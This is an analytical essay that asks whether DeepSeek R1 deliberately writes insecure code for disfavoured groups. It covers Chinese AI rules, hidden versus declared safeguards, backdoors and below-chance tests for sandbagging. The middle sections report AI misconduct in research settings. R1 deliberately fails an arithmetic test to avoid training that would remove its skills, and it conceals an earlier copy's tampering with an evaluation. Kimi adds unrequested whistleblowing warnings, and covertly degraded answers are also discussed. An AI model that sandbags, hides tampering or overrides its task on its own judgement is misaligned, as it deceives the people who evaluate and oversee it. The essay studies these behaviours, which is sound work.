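The rules that CrowdStrike cited are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They took effect on 15 August 2023, 17 months before DeepSeek released R1. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites separatism or undermines national unity.

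None of the 24 articles calls for worse work for anybody, and some call for the opposite. Article 4 also requires companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith and region when they design algorithms and choose training data, and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. On paper, a company that trained its model to write worse code for Uyghurs would violate Article 4, the same article that requires its political training.

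Article 14 comes closest to a directive. A company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must respond with measures such as warnings, "limiting functions" or ending the service. China bans Falun Gong, so a company might apply this article to a request on the group's behalf. That could explain a refusal, but the article doesn't require companies to supply code that looks complete but is insecure. It also doesn't obviously apply to a bank in Tibet, which isn't illegal.

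The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They could still affect users elsewhere, because a developer may train one model for both markets.

A more detailed national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025, too late to influence the original R1. But its drafters, who included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, built on technical guidance from February 2024.

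Under the standard, companies should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others. To check this, its reference methods call for at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set must include questions about ethnicity, beliefs and geography. Companies must also make their models' answers more helpful and regularly inspect the models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates.

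An appendix lists the risks that companies should guard against. For sensitive uses such as automatic control and financial information services, these risks include unreliable content that "cannot help the user". Insecure code for an industrial control system seems to fit this description.

The standard could also have a side effect. Companies must filter all their training data for illegal content, and may use keywords to do it. The reference methods call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each type of content that violates socialist values. If "Falun Gong" is on a company's list, a crude filter might remove much of the ordinary text that mentions the group, along with the political text. The model would then have fewer examples of the name in ordinary use.

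Practice may differ from the written rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified that year, driven by requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

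Finding no order to sabotage in these texts is weak evidence that none exists, since a government would probably keep one secret. If a real order had a 5% chance of appearing in the published rules, not finding it there should reduce the odds of a directive by only 5%. The texts are more useful as evidence for political training, because they give companies a clear legal reason to do it.

Better records may exist, but outsiders can't see them. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires companies under inspection to explain their training data sources, labelling rules and algorithms to regulators.

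### Limits that a company declares

Claude Fable 5's visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 is a declared limit. When Anthropic released Fable, it announced that the fallback covered requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers using the API get an error with a stated reason instead, unless they choose to have another model answer.

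Routing some requests to another model can look like a gap in quality, even when the routing is disclosed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's runs, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. The 3.7-point difference is close to the 4.4-point gap for Tibet in CrowdStrike's data. With five runs per task, some of the 3.7 points could be chance.

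If an investigator sent CrowdStrike's prompts to Fable, the phrase "for a cybersecurity company tracking malicious hackers" might trigger the cybersecurity classifier more often than "for a healthcare provider" does, so a weaker model would write more of the security company's code. Anthropic tells users each time Fable's answer is handed to a weaker model, so the investigator could count those answers separately. Without these notices, the result could look like bias against security companies.

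The fallback rules also change. By August 2026, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, so anyone comparing Fable's June and September answers might be comparing two different fallback models.

### Limits that a company hides

Fable 5's original, hidden safeguard against frontier AI development was harder to detect. Anthropic expected it to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original wording preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have a 74% chance of containing no affected answers. Even a sample the size of CrowdStrike's, 30,250 requests, would contain only about nine. Random testing is therefore almost useless for finding a narrow directive, so the investigator has to guess what might trigger it.

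*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic later called this the wrong tradeoff, but a company that wanted to disadvantage a particular group would have the same practical reasons for secrecy.

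Weakening a model while it runs can leave signs in its reasoning. Anthropic reports in its system card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase apparent distress. An investigator could look for similar failures in reasoning traces, but a well-made intervention might not cause any.

Two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic replaced its description of the hidden safeguard with a description of the new, visible version. The changelog records the change, but the original wording survives only in copies like Willison's, so investigators should save dated copies of a company's policies before they start testing.

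Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules against models secretly giving worse work. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is Claude's best. Claude does not have to give its reasons for declining. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly asks models to say when they are not following an instruction, rather than silently giving a lower-quality result.

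Because a company can still interfere with a model's answers while the model is running, Forethought proposes that companies apply the same rules to the whole system, including classifiers and hidden prompts, and pledge not to use undisclosed interventions. An employee who discovered one could then cite a clear promise. The pledge would make a secret directive riskier to carry out, though it would not prove that none existed. Forethought also warns that governments could press AI companies to alter answers, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

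### Altered instructions in Grok

In May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that somebody had changed the prompt of its Grok chatbot on X without authorisation. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Users had already noticed that Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that the change violated its policies, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

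This case concerned political answers, not the quality of Grok's work for different audiences. But it confirms that one person can change a deployed model's behaviour with a few lines of text, without retraining it. Finding a hidden instruction would also not be enough to prove a company policy, because someone may have added it against the company's rules, as xAI says happened here.

Later in 2025, Grok answered that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren cites this as an example of the unexpected results of imposing an ideology on a model. To tell whether an instruction or training caused the answer, an investigator would need to see the full prompt or run the same weights without it.

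### What running the raw weights rules out

CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself, so DeepSeek couldn't have caused the results by adding hidden instructions or filters, routing requests to a weaker model, or steering the model while it ran. DeepSeek also couldn't have discriminated between accounts, because it had no way of knowing who was using the model.

This argument has a small gap, because developers usually publish a chat template with the weights. This is a short file that arranges messages in the format the model expects, and it can also add text. The template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, inserts a default system prompt if the user doesn't supply one. A template could in principle add an instruction whenever a certain word appeared, so the investigator should read it. Anyone else who downloads the model can read it too, so it would be a poor place to hide an instruction.

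Running the raw weights doesn't rule out anything that happened in training. Researchers have trained experimental models to write insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt, so DeepSeek could have done this too. But accidental associations from pretraining or political training would also be in the weights.

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, and nobody can change a copy that someone else has already downloaded. An order or standard that came later therefore can't explain a gap in the original R1.

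Even if the raw weights show no gap, the company's service could still have one, and the service is what most customers use. To test it, the investigator can send the same prompts to the API and to a private copy of the model, with the same settings, and compare the gap between Tibet and the placebo in each. This takes as many answers as comparing the gaps in a base model and a tuned one. The investigator also has to confirm that the API is running the same version as the private copy.

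### Whether the flaws look planned

CrowdStrike's examples mostly support its view that DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 specifically to write insecure code. R1's payment code for the Tibetan bank had serious security flaws, but it wasn't valid PHP. The bank's programmers would notice that it didn't run the first time they tried it, before the flaws could lose the bank any money. A competent saboteur would want code that passed its tests and contained a hard-to-find flaw.

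The website for Uyghurs looks more like sabotage, because it worked and exposed its users' data. But the flaw was easy to find, since anyone who opened the admin panel would see that it didn't require a password. R1's refusals are also hard to reconcile with a plan to sabotage Falun Gong's software, because R1 refused 45% of the requests, and a refusal doesn't supply the group with insecure code.

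The effect is also too small to help an attacker much. If the flaws are independent, a customer who received ten programs would have a 92% chance of getting at least one with a flaw at the 22.8% rate for an industrial control system with no named location, and a 96% chance at the 27.2% rate for Tibet. An attacker who needed only one way in would gain very little from that difference. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike chose its most extreme results to publish. If so, the typical gain would be even smaller.

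On the other hand, a planner who wanted to be able to deny the directive might choose small, irregular effects. Common mistakes look accidental, and an occasional program that doesn't run would make the pattern look even less deliberate. The planner might also expect outsiders to test the weights, and make the effect too small for a typical study to detect.

This possibility keeps a directive from being ruled out, but it doesn't make one more likely. The accidental explanations also predict small, irregular effects, without assuming a careful planner. Suppose that half of all deliberate directives would produce a pattern like R1's, and that 90% of accidental causes would. Seeing the pattern should then cut the odds of a directive by almost half. These numbers are illustrative, but the odds would fall with any realistic numbers, because some planners would have wanted a larger effect.

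The kinds of flaws could be better evidence than their number. If R1 simply writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet, that code should have more of every kind of mistake, including syntax errors and missing features. Planned sabotage should produce working programs, with the extra flaws concentrated in a few types that an attacker could exploit. Security experts could classify the flaws in the Tibet and placebo code without knowing which is which, and an investigator could then compare the two sets.

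CrowdStrike's data may be large enough to show whether the extra flaws share a pattern. If the gap averaged 4.4 percentage points over its 3,000 requests that mentioned Tibet, there would be about 130 extra flawed programs. If 40 of those generated passwords in the same unusual and predictable way, and almost none of the placebo programs did, an accident would be hard to believe. If the extra flaws were a mixture of ordinary mistakes, a directive would be less likely, though someone planning one could have imitated such a mixture.

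### The below-chance test

A different test checks whether a model can identify the right answer but avoids giving it. The investigator shows the model two versions of a function, one secure and one not, and asks which is secure. A model that cannot tell secure code from insecure code will be right about half the time. If the tested model is right much less often, it must be using information about which answer is correct, because guessing would do better.

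Psychologists use the same idea to identify people who fake cognitive problems. Somebody who guesses on 100 two-option questions has less than a 1% chance of getting 37 or fewer right. In a person, such a low score is strong evidence of deliberately avoiding the right answers, but people who are faking rarely score that badly, so a normal score doesn't show that somebody is trying.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test, and each had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics), once normally and once after being told to underperform deliberately, as if it were a much weaker model. On about a third of the questions, Cacioli also tried telling the models to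 choose the answer least likely to be correct. The table shows each model's average score across the four subjects.

| Model | Normal | Told to underperform | Told to choose the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45% | 43% | 6% |
| Llama | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Phi | 42% | 39% | 5% |

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance when Cacioli told the models to underperform. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. Llama followed it, but by favouring certain answer positions, choosing the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. On physics questions where the fifth option was correct, this raised its accuracy by 33 points.

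Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more specific. Cacioli reports that their low scores would remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but this seems to be true of only four of the eight scores. With about 167 questions per subject, Phi's 8.4% on law could easily be chance, and Qwen's 12% on law was above the 10% expected from guessing. Still, each model's combined scores were far too low to be explained by guessing.

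The trial shows that a model can deliberately underperform without scoring below chance, so a lack of below-chance scores for R1 would be little evidence against a directive. Cacioli notes that larger models might underperform in a more sophisticated way, which the test could detect. Llama's behaviour suggests also comparing how often a model chooses each position for Tibet and for the placebos.

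R1's reported gap is also much too small for the basic test to detect. Suppose R1 normally identifies the secure function 90% of the time, and mentioning Tibet makes it deliberately choose the wrong one in 5.7% of the cases it would otherwise get right, the share implied by CrowdStrike's rates. Its score would fall to about 85%. To score below 50%, it would have to deliberately choose the wrong function in more than 44% of those cases.

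An investigator can make the test more sensitive by concentrating on the questions where the gap occurs. They first ask every question many times with "based in Tibet" and with a placebo, and pick out those that R1 gets wrong much more often for Tibet. They then ask these questions again with the options shuffled. Only the new answers count, because some questions will have been picked by chance. If R1 now chose the insecure function 80% of the time for Tibet and 10% of the time for the placebo, it would clearly be able to identify the secure function but be giving the wrong answer for Tibet.

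The placebo is essential because a model can score below chance without deliberately choosing wrong answers. If an insecure way of writing a function is very common in public code, the model may choose it over the secure one for every customer. A below-chance score for Tibet suggests avoidance related to the audience only if the placebo score does not also fall below chance.

Even that result would not show who or what caused the avoidance. In Cacioli's trial, the cause was an instruction in the prompt. In R1, it could be a trigger that DeepSeek trained into the model, examples that an outsider planted in the training data, or disapproval that the model learned by accident. Models can apparently consider underperforming without any directive. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 without its usual training against harmful requests sometimes considered refusing or deliberately underperforming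 on harmful or potentially harmful biology tasks. To attribute similar behaviour in R1 to a directive, an investigator would need evidence of a decision, such as internal instructions, training examples that DeepSeek wrote for the purpose, or testimony from someone involved.

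## Comparing the explanations in one investigation

Most tests of audience-dependent quality produce results that fit more than one explanation. For example, if a gap appears only after instruction tuning, the cause could be political training, an order to sabotage, or disapproval that the base model lacks. An investigator should work out in advance which results would distinguish the explanations.

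### What each explanation predicts

The table describes the gap in code quality between a disfavoured audience and a placebo. An asterisk means that at least one other explanation in the same row makes the same prediction. The directive column assumes that the developer implemented the directive during instruction tuning, and the tuning column assumes political training.

| Test | Deliberate directive | Biased training data | Side effect of tuning | Inferred badness |
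|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and tuned model | Only in tuned model* | In both | Only in tuned model* | Only in tuned model* |
| Chinese and Western model, for Falun Gong or Uyghurs | Only in Chinese model* | In both | Only in Chinese model* | Only in Chinese model* |
| Islamic State and Falun Gong | Larger for Falun Gong* | No clear prediction | Larger for Falun Gong* | Larger for Islamic State |
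| Invented place | No gap* | No gap* | No gap* | No gap* |
| Good purpose stated | Same gap* | Same gap* | Same gap* | Smaller gap |
| Expert work requested | Same gap* | Smaller gap | Same gap* | Same gap* |

The predictions for a directive and for political training are identical in every row, so these tests cannot distinguish sabotage from an accidental effect of censorship. That would take other evidence, such as internal documents or flaws too alike to be accidental. The tests are better at identifying biased data and inferred badness. The invented place does not help separate the four explanations, but a gap in quality there would suggest that unfamiliar names or extra text cause part of the problem.

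Comparing base and tuned models can't separate inferred badness from a side effect of tuning, because a model may need tuning before it disapproves of anything. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result, which the model had to predict. Base models mostly treated the coin as fair, while most tuned models favoured the result that led to the harmless task. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias appeared during preference training. It never appeared in OLMo 3 Think, a related model that went through the same stages but with preference data about reasoning instead of chat answers.

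Other attitudes may hardly change during preference training. *CrowS-Pairs* tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one, and a score of 0.5 means no preference. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo 2 model scored 0.591 after training on example answers and 0.599 after preference training. An investigator therefore has to measure the code gap itself at each stage.

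Chinese and Western models also differ in more than politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and the Western models at most 2.8%. Pan and Xu compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English to check whether Chinese training text explained this, and found that language mattered much less than where the model came from. The difference between Chinese and Western models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weakness could not fully explain it. Pan and Xu warn that the comparison is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Both checks would work for code, with placebos replacing the less sensitive topics.

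Results from one Chinese model can't be assumed to apply to the others. In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 switched much less often, except on Taiwan. Yet in Booz Allen's tests of code for a US government agency, Kimi K2.5 had no gap and Qwen3-Coder had the largest. If political training makes code worse, we would expect the opposite order. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the two studies used different Qwen models and a US agency is not a group that Beijing suppresses.

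### One experiment for all four

A single experiment can include audiences for which the explanations predict different results. Beijing disfavours Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, but they are not widely judged harmful elsewhere. The Islamic State is widely judged harmful in both China and the West. The Wallisians, from a small French island territory in the Pacific, are politically neutral and presumably have little code online. Tokelau would be a worse choice because scammers long favoured its free web addresses, which a model may associate with insecure sites.

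The invented Velmorans would show the effect of an unfamiliar name, and a dozen placebos, such as beekeepers, would show the effect of adding any phrase. Including a persecuted minority with no connection to China, such as the Yazidis, would also help. CEIAS found that questions about topics such as the treatment of ethnic minorities triggered official messaging whichever country they concerned. If a Chinese model wrote worse code for Yazidis as well as for Uyghurs, it might be reacting to persecuted minorities in general.

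Prompts that name an audience would all use the same form, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "run by beekeepers", and some prompts would name nobody. Each audience would appear with two purposes, a children's hospital and a warehouse, each with and without a request for expert work, making 32 combinations. With 30,250 requests per model, the number CrowdStrike used, each audience would get about 3,800 answers. That should be enough to detect a gap of the size reported for Tibet if the tasks are varied.

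The request for expert work should avoid threats and deadlines. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) reports that prompts using pressure produced code that was less correct and had more security problems than code from neutral prompts. A plain instruction to make an effort may also work better than flattery, as it did in the incentive study by Zhou and Ackerman.

For the Chinese model, the investigator could use DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero, V3 and R1. For the Western one, they could use OLMo 3.1 Instruct, which has public checkpoints for its base model and each later stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists similar public checkpoints for three smaller Western models, which could show whether a result holds beyond OLMo. R1 is about 20 times the size of OLMo 3.1, so the investigator should compare each model's gap with that model's own placebos rather than comparing the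 two models' raw flaw rates. Qwen3-Coder would be a closer match to OLMo 3.1 in size, and the evidence of a gap is strongest for it.

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does any added phrase make the code worse? | Placebos and prompts that name nobody |
| Is having little code online enough to cause a gap? | Wallisians and placebos, in the base models |
| Is the gap for groups Beijing disfavours specific to the Chinese model? | Falun Gong and Uyghurs against placebos, in both models |
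| Does a harmful client get worse code without Chinese political training? | Islamic State and placebos, in the Western model |
| When in training did the gap appear? | The same gap at successive checkpoints |
| Does the model care what the client will use the program for? | Hospital and warehouse, for each audience |
| Is the model matching the quality it expects from the audience? | Prompts with and without the request for expert work |

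Suppose the Western model wrote worse code for the Islamic State but not for Uyghurs, and the Chinese model wrote worse code for both. Only the Uyghur gap would then need an explanation specific to China. If both base models also wrote worse code for the Wallisians, biased training data would become a more plausible cause of the Uyghur gap too, but the investigator would still have to check whether the code in that data that mentions each group is poor.

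Refusals will complicate the Islamic State results in the tuned models, though probably not in the base models. The investigator should publish the results for every combination, which CrowdStrike did not do.

### From behaviour to motive

A clear pattern of gaps may not show why the model behaves as it does. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, offers a method for investigating the cause. The investigator reads reasoning traces to form hypotheses, tests them by changing the prompt or the model's environment, and looks for agreement between different kinds of evidence. Agreement matters because there is no record of the model's true motive to check the answer against.

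Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues describe several of the cases in detail. Singh and Kroiz also failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. In one case, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar. A file revealed that the company's main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi blew the whistle by adding a warning to the investors. When the researchers replaced the file's contents with something harmless, Kimi never did.

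Kimi's traces suggested several motives, so the researchers removed them one at a time. Removing the ethical content, by having the client track vehicles instead of people, cut the rate from 65% to 35%. Removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors cut it by only about 10 points. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together.

Kimi's own account of its motives was less reliable. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned investors and the law more often than ethics, so counting the reasons it gave would have led to the wrong main cause. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which agreed with the experiments.

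A case involving an updated DeepSeek-R1 is closer to the problem of insecure code, because R1 did bad work on purpose. It deliberately failed an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a score above 50% would lead to training that removed its skills. The traces showed that R1 was often confused about whether the user wanted it to fail, although its behavior looked like self-preservation. Making the user's wishes clearer cut the rate of deliberate failure to 4.2%.

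The arithmetic test shows that R1 can wrongly infer that it should do bad work, which is one explanation experts offered for its insecure code. An investigator could add a sentence saying that the customer wants secure code, but would then have to check how R1 interpreted it. In the arithmetic test, R1 still failed deliberately in 34.9% of runs with an added sentence about measuring its "maximum mathematical capabilities". In many traces, R1 mentioned the sentence and then gave reasons to disregard it.

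Changing the prompt can also have unintended effects. When Singh and colleagues presented a test as a casual game, another Kimi model cheated less, but it also more often treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Similarly, changing a warehouse to a children's hospital might make the model more careful because medical records are involved, whatever it thinks of the client. The placebo groups therefore need the same change.

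Editing reasoning traces can provide a different kind of evidence. In another test, R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself admitting that it had tampered with an evaluation. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a human employee. The researchers then let R1 reason about the original note, but repeatedly replaced any sentence in its reasoning about who had written the note. Concealment fell to 33.0%. Both methods showed that it mattered who wrote the note, but editing the trace reduced concealment much less than changing the writer did.

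For insecure code, changing the purpose, editing the trace and steering the model would be three reasonably different methods. But if the same LLM judge graded the code in all three, their results could agree because of a bias in the judge.

### Causes that hide one another

The funding email also shows how testing one factor at a time can miss a cause. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the whistleblowing rate only from 65% to 59%, which could easily be chance. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers, along with a line revealing that the company had misdescribed its client to investors, the same change of country lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

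Singh and colleagues describe this as an interaction, in which the country matters once Kimi can no longer rely on the misdescription as a reason. Simple overlap between causes could produce much the same result. The formula for the smallest share of answers that an influence must have affected, (f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀), can be applied to whistleblowing too:

original prompt: (65 − 59) / (100 − 59) = 15%

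other motives removed: (19 − 3) / (100 − 3) = 16%

So the country may have been enough to cause whistleblowing in about the same share of runs in both comparisons. With the original prompt, most of those runs would have ended in whistleblowing anyway, for other reasons. A third comparison fits this explanation less well. When the prompt kept the misdescription but not the other triggers, changing the country lowered the rate from 18% to 13%, which would put that share at about 6%. That difference could be chance if each version had only about 100 runs.

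The same overlap can hide an audience effect in code when most programs are flawed anyway, as they were in the failed replication. Two causes can also hide each other. R1 might write worse code for Falun Gong both because it disapproves of the group and because political training has taught it to reason less when it sees the name. If either cause is enough to spoil the same programs, stating a good purpose will not help because R1 will still reason too little, and making it reason for longer will not help because it will still disapprove. An investigator who tried each remedy separately would wrongly reject both causes, since only the two remedies together would close the gap. The combined experiment therefore pairs every audience with every purpose and request, and it is worth adding the most promising other remedies in combination too.

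### Weighing two clues

Until somebody runs such an experiment, we can use Bayes' rule to weigh the clues that CrowdStrike and the Post have published. For each explanation, we multiply its starting probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the clue if that explanation were true. We then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

The likelihoods in this illustrative example are judgements, not measurements. The example starts each explanation at a probability of 25% and uses two clues. First, DeepSeek's distilled model has gaps at least as large as R1's, although Meta pretrained it. Second, R1's highest reported flaw rate was for the Islamic State.

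| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of distilled-model clue | Likelihood of Islamic State peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate directive | 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Biased training data | 25% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Side effect of tuning | 25% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Inferred badness | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 51% |

For a directive, the two likelihoods multiply to 0.12. The four products add up to 0.94, and 0.12 is 13% of that.

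Biased data gets a low likelihood for the distilled model because Meta's training text would need to contain the same pattern as DeepSeek's. A directive gets a low likelihood for the Islamic State result because Falun Gong and Taiwan would be more obvious targets. Tuning gets 0.4 as a compromise, since political training should affect Falun Gong most, but refusal training covers terrorists heavily and might well produce a peak for the Islamic State. Much of tuning's lead over a directive comes from allowing for refusal training in this way.

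Other reasonable likelihoods change the ranking.

| Change | Directive | Data | Tuning | Inferred badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 6% | 30% | 51% |
| Leave out the Islamic State peak | 29% | 10% | 33% | 29% |
| Leave out the distilled-model clue | 12% | 18% | 24% | 47% |
| Raise tuning's likelihood for the peak to 0.8 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 39% |
| Lower the distilled-model likelihoods to 0.3 for a directive and 0.4 for tuning | 8% | 8% | 21% | 63% |

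The peak flaw rate, for the Islamic State, could be left out of the comparison because R1 refused most requests for that group, which makes the measured rate unreliable. Without the peak, instruction tuning is narrowly the most likely explanation, and a directive is as likely as the model inferring that a group is bad.

The last row is based on *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), which trained new models on answers from models with hidden habits, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. When a new model had the same pretrained base as the original, it often admitted to the habit when asked. On the most direct version of the test, the new models' admission rate averaged 65% at its peak, compared with 22% for the originals. Admissions increased much less in a new model with a different base, though that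 model was also far smaller.

DeepSeek's distilled Llama model has a different base from R1, so a hidden habit might not have passed to it from R1. In that case, a directive or R1's tuning would explain the distilled model's gap less well. But DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, compared with only about 32,000 for Prasanna and colleagues. If some of DeepSeek's examples openly contained worse code for certain groups, the distilled model could have learned the habit from them whatever its base.

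The starting probabilities also affect the result. Someone who starts with a 57% probability of a directive and splits the rest equally among the other explanations would end with a directive and inferred badness tied at 37%. LaHood, the congressman who saw the research as evidence of the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, could accept every likelihood in the original example and still favour a directive if he started above 57%.

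All these versions also assume that the gap is real and that one of the four explanations accounts for it. A fifth possibility is that chance, distraction or a biased judge produced the results. If all five start at 20% and the fifth has likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4, it ends at 18%, and inferred badness falls to 42%.

### When several causes are at work

Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the explanations are mutually exclusive, but CrowdStrike's account combines two of them, a side effect of tuning and inferred badness. If that account is right, it makes little sense to ask which of the two is more likely.

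An investigator could treat each combination of causes as a separate explanation, but four causes make 15 combinations, far too many to tell apart with two clues. If the investigator adds only CrowdStrike's combination of inferred badness and tuning, there are five explanations. If each starts at 20%, and the combination has likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.6, the combination ends at 31%, inferred badness alone at 35%, and tuning alone at 21%. The probability that inferred badness plays some part is then 66%, and the probability that tuning does is 51%. Some of that increase comes from the starting assumptions, since each of these two causes now appears in two of the five explanations.

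The cause may differ from group to group, so the Islamic State peak is weak evidence about the cause for a bank in Tibet. For Tibet alone, leaving the peak out is more reasonable, and instruction tuning is then narrowly ahead. The 51% for inferred badness should not be applied to every group in CrowdStrike's study.

When causes are mixed, the investigator learns more by removing each one and measuring how much of the gap disappears. The shares may not add up to 100%. If R1 writes worse code for Tibet only when it has both a negative association and a reason to act on it, removing either one will close the whole 4.4-point gap, and the shares will add up to 200%. If either cause is enough to spoil the same programs, removing only one will close none of the gap, and removing both will close all of it. The investigator therefore has to measure the gap four times: with both causes present, with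 each one removed alone, and with both removed.
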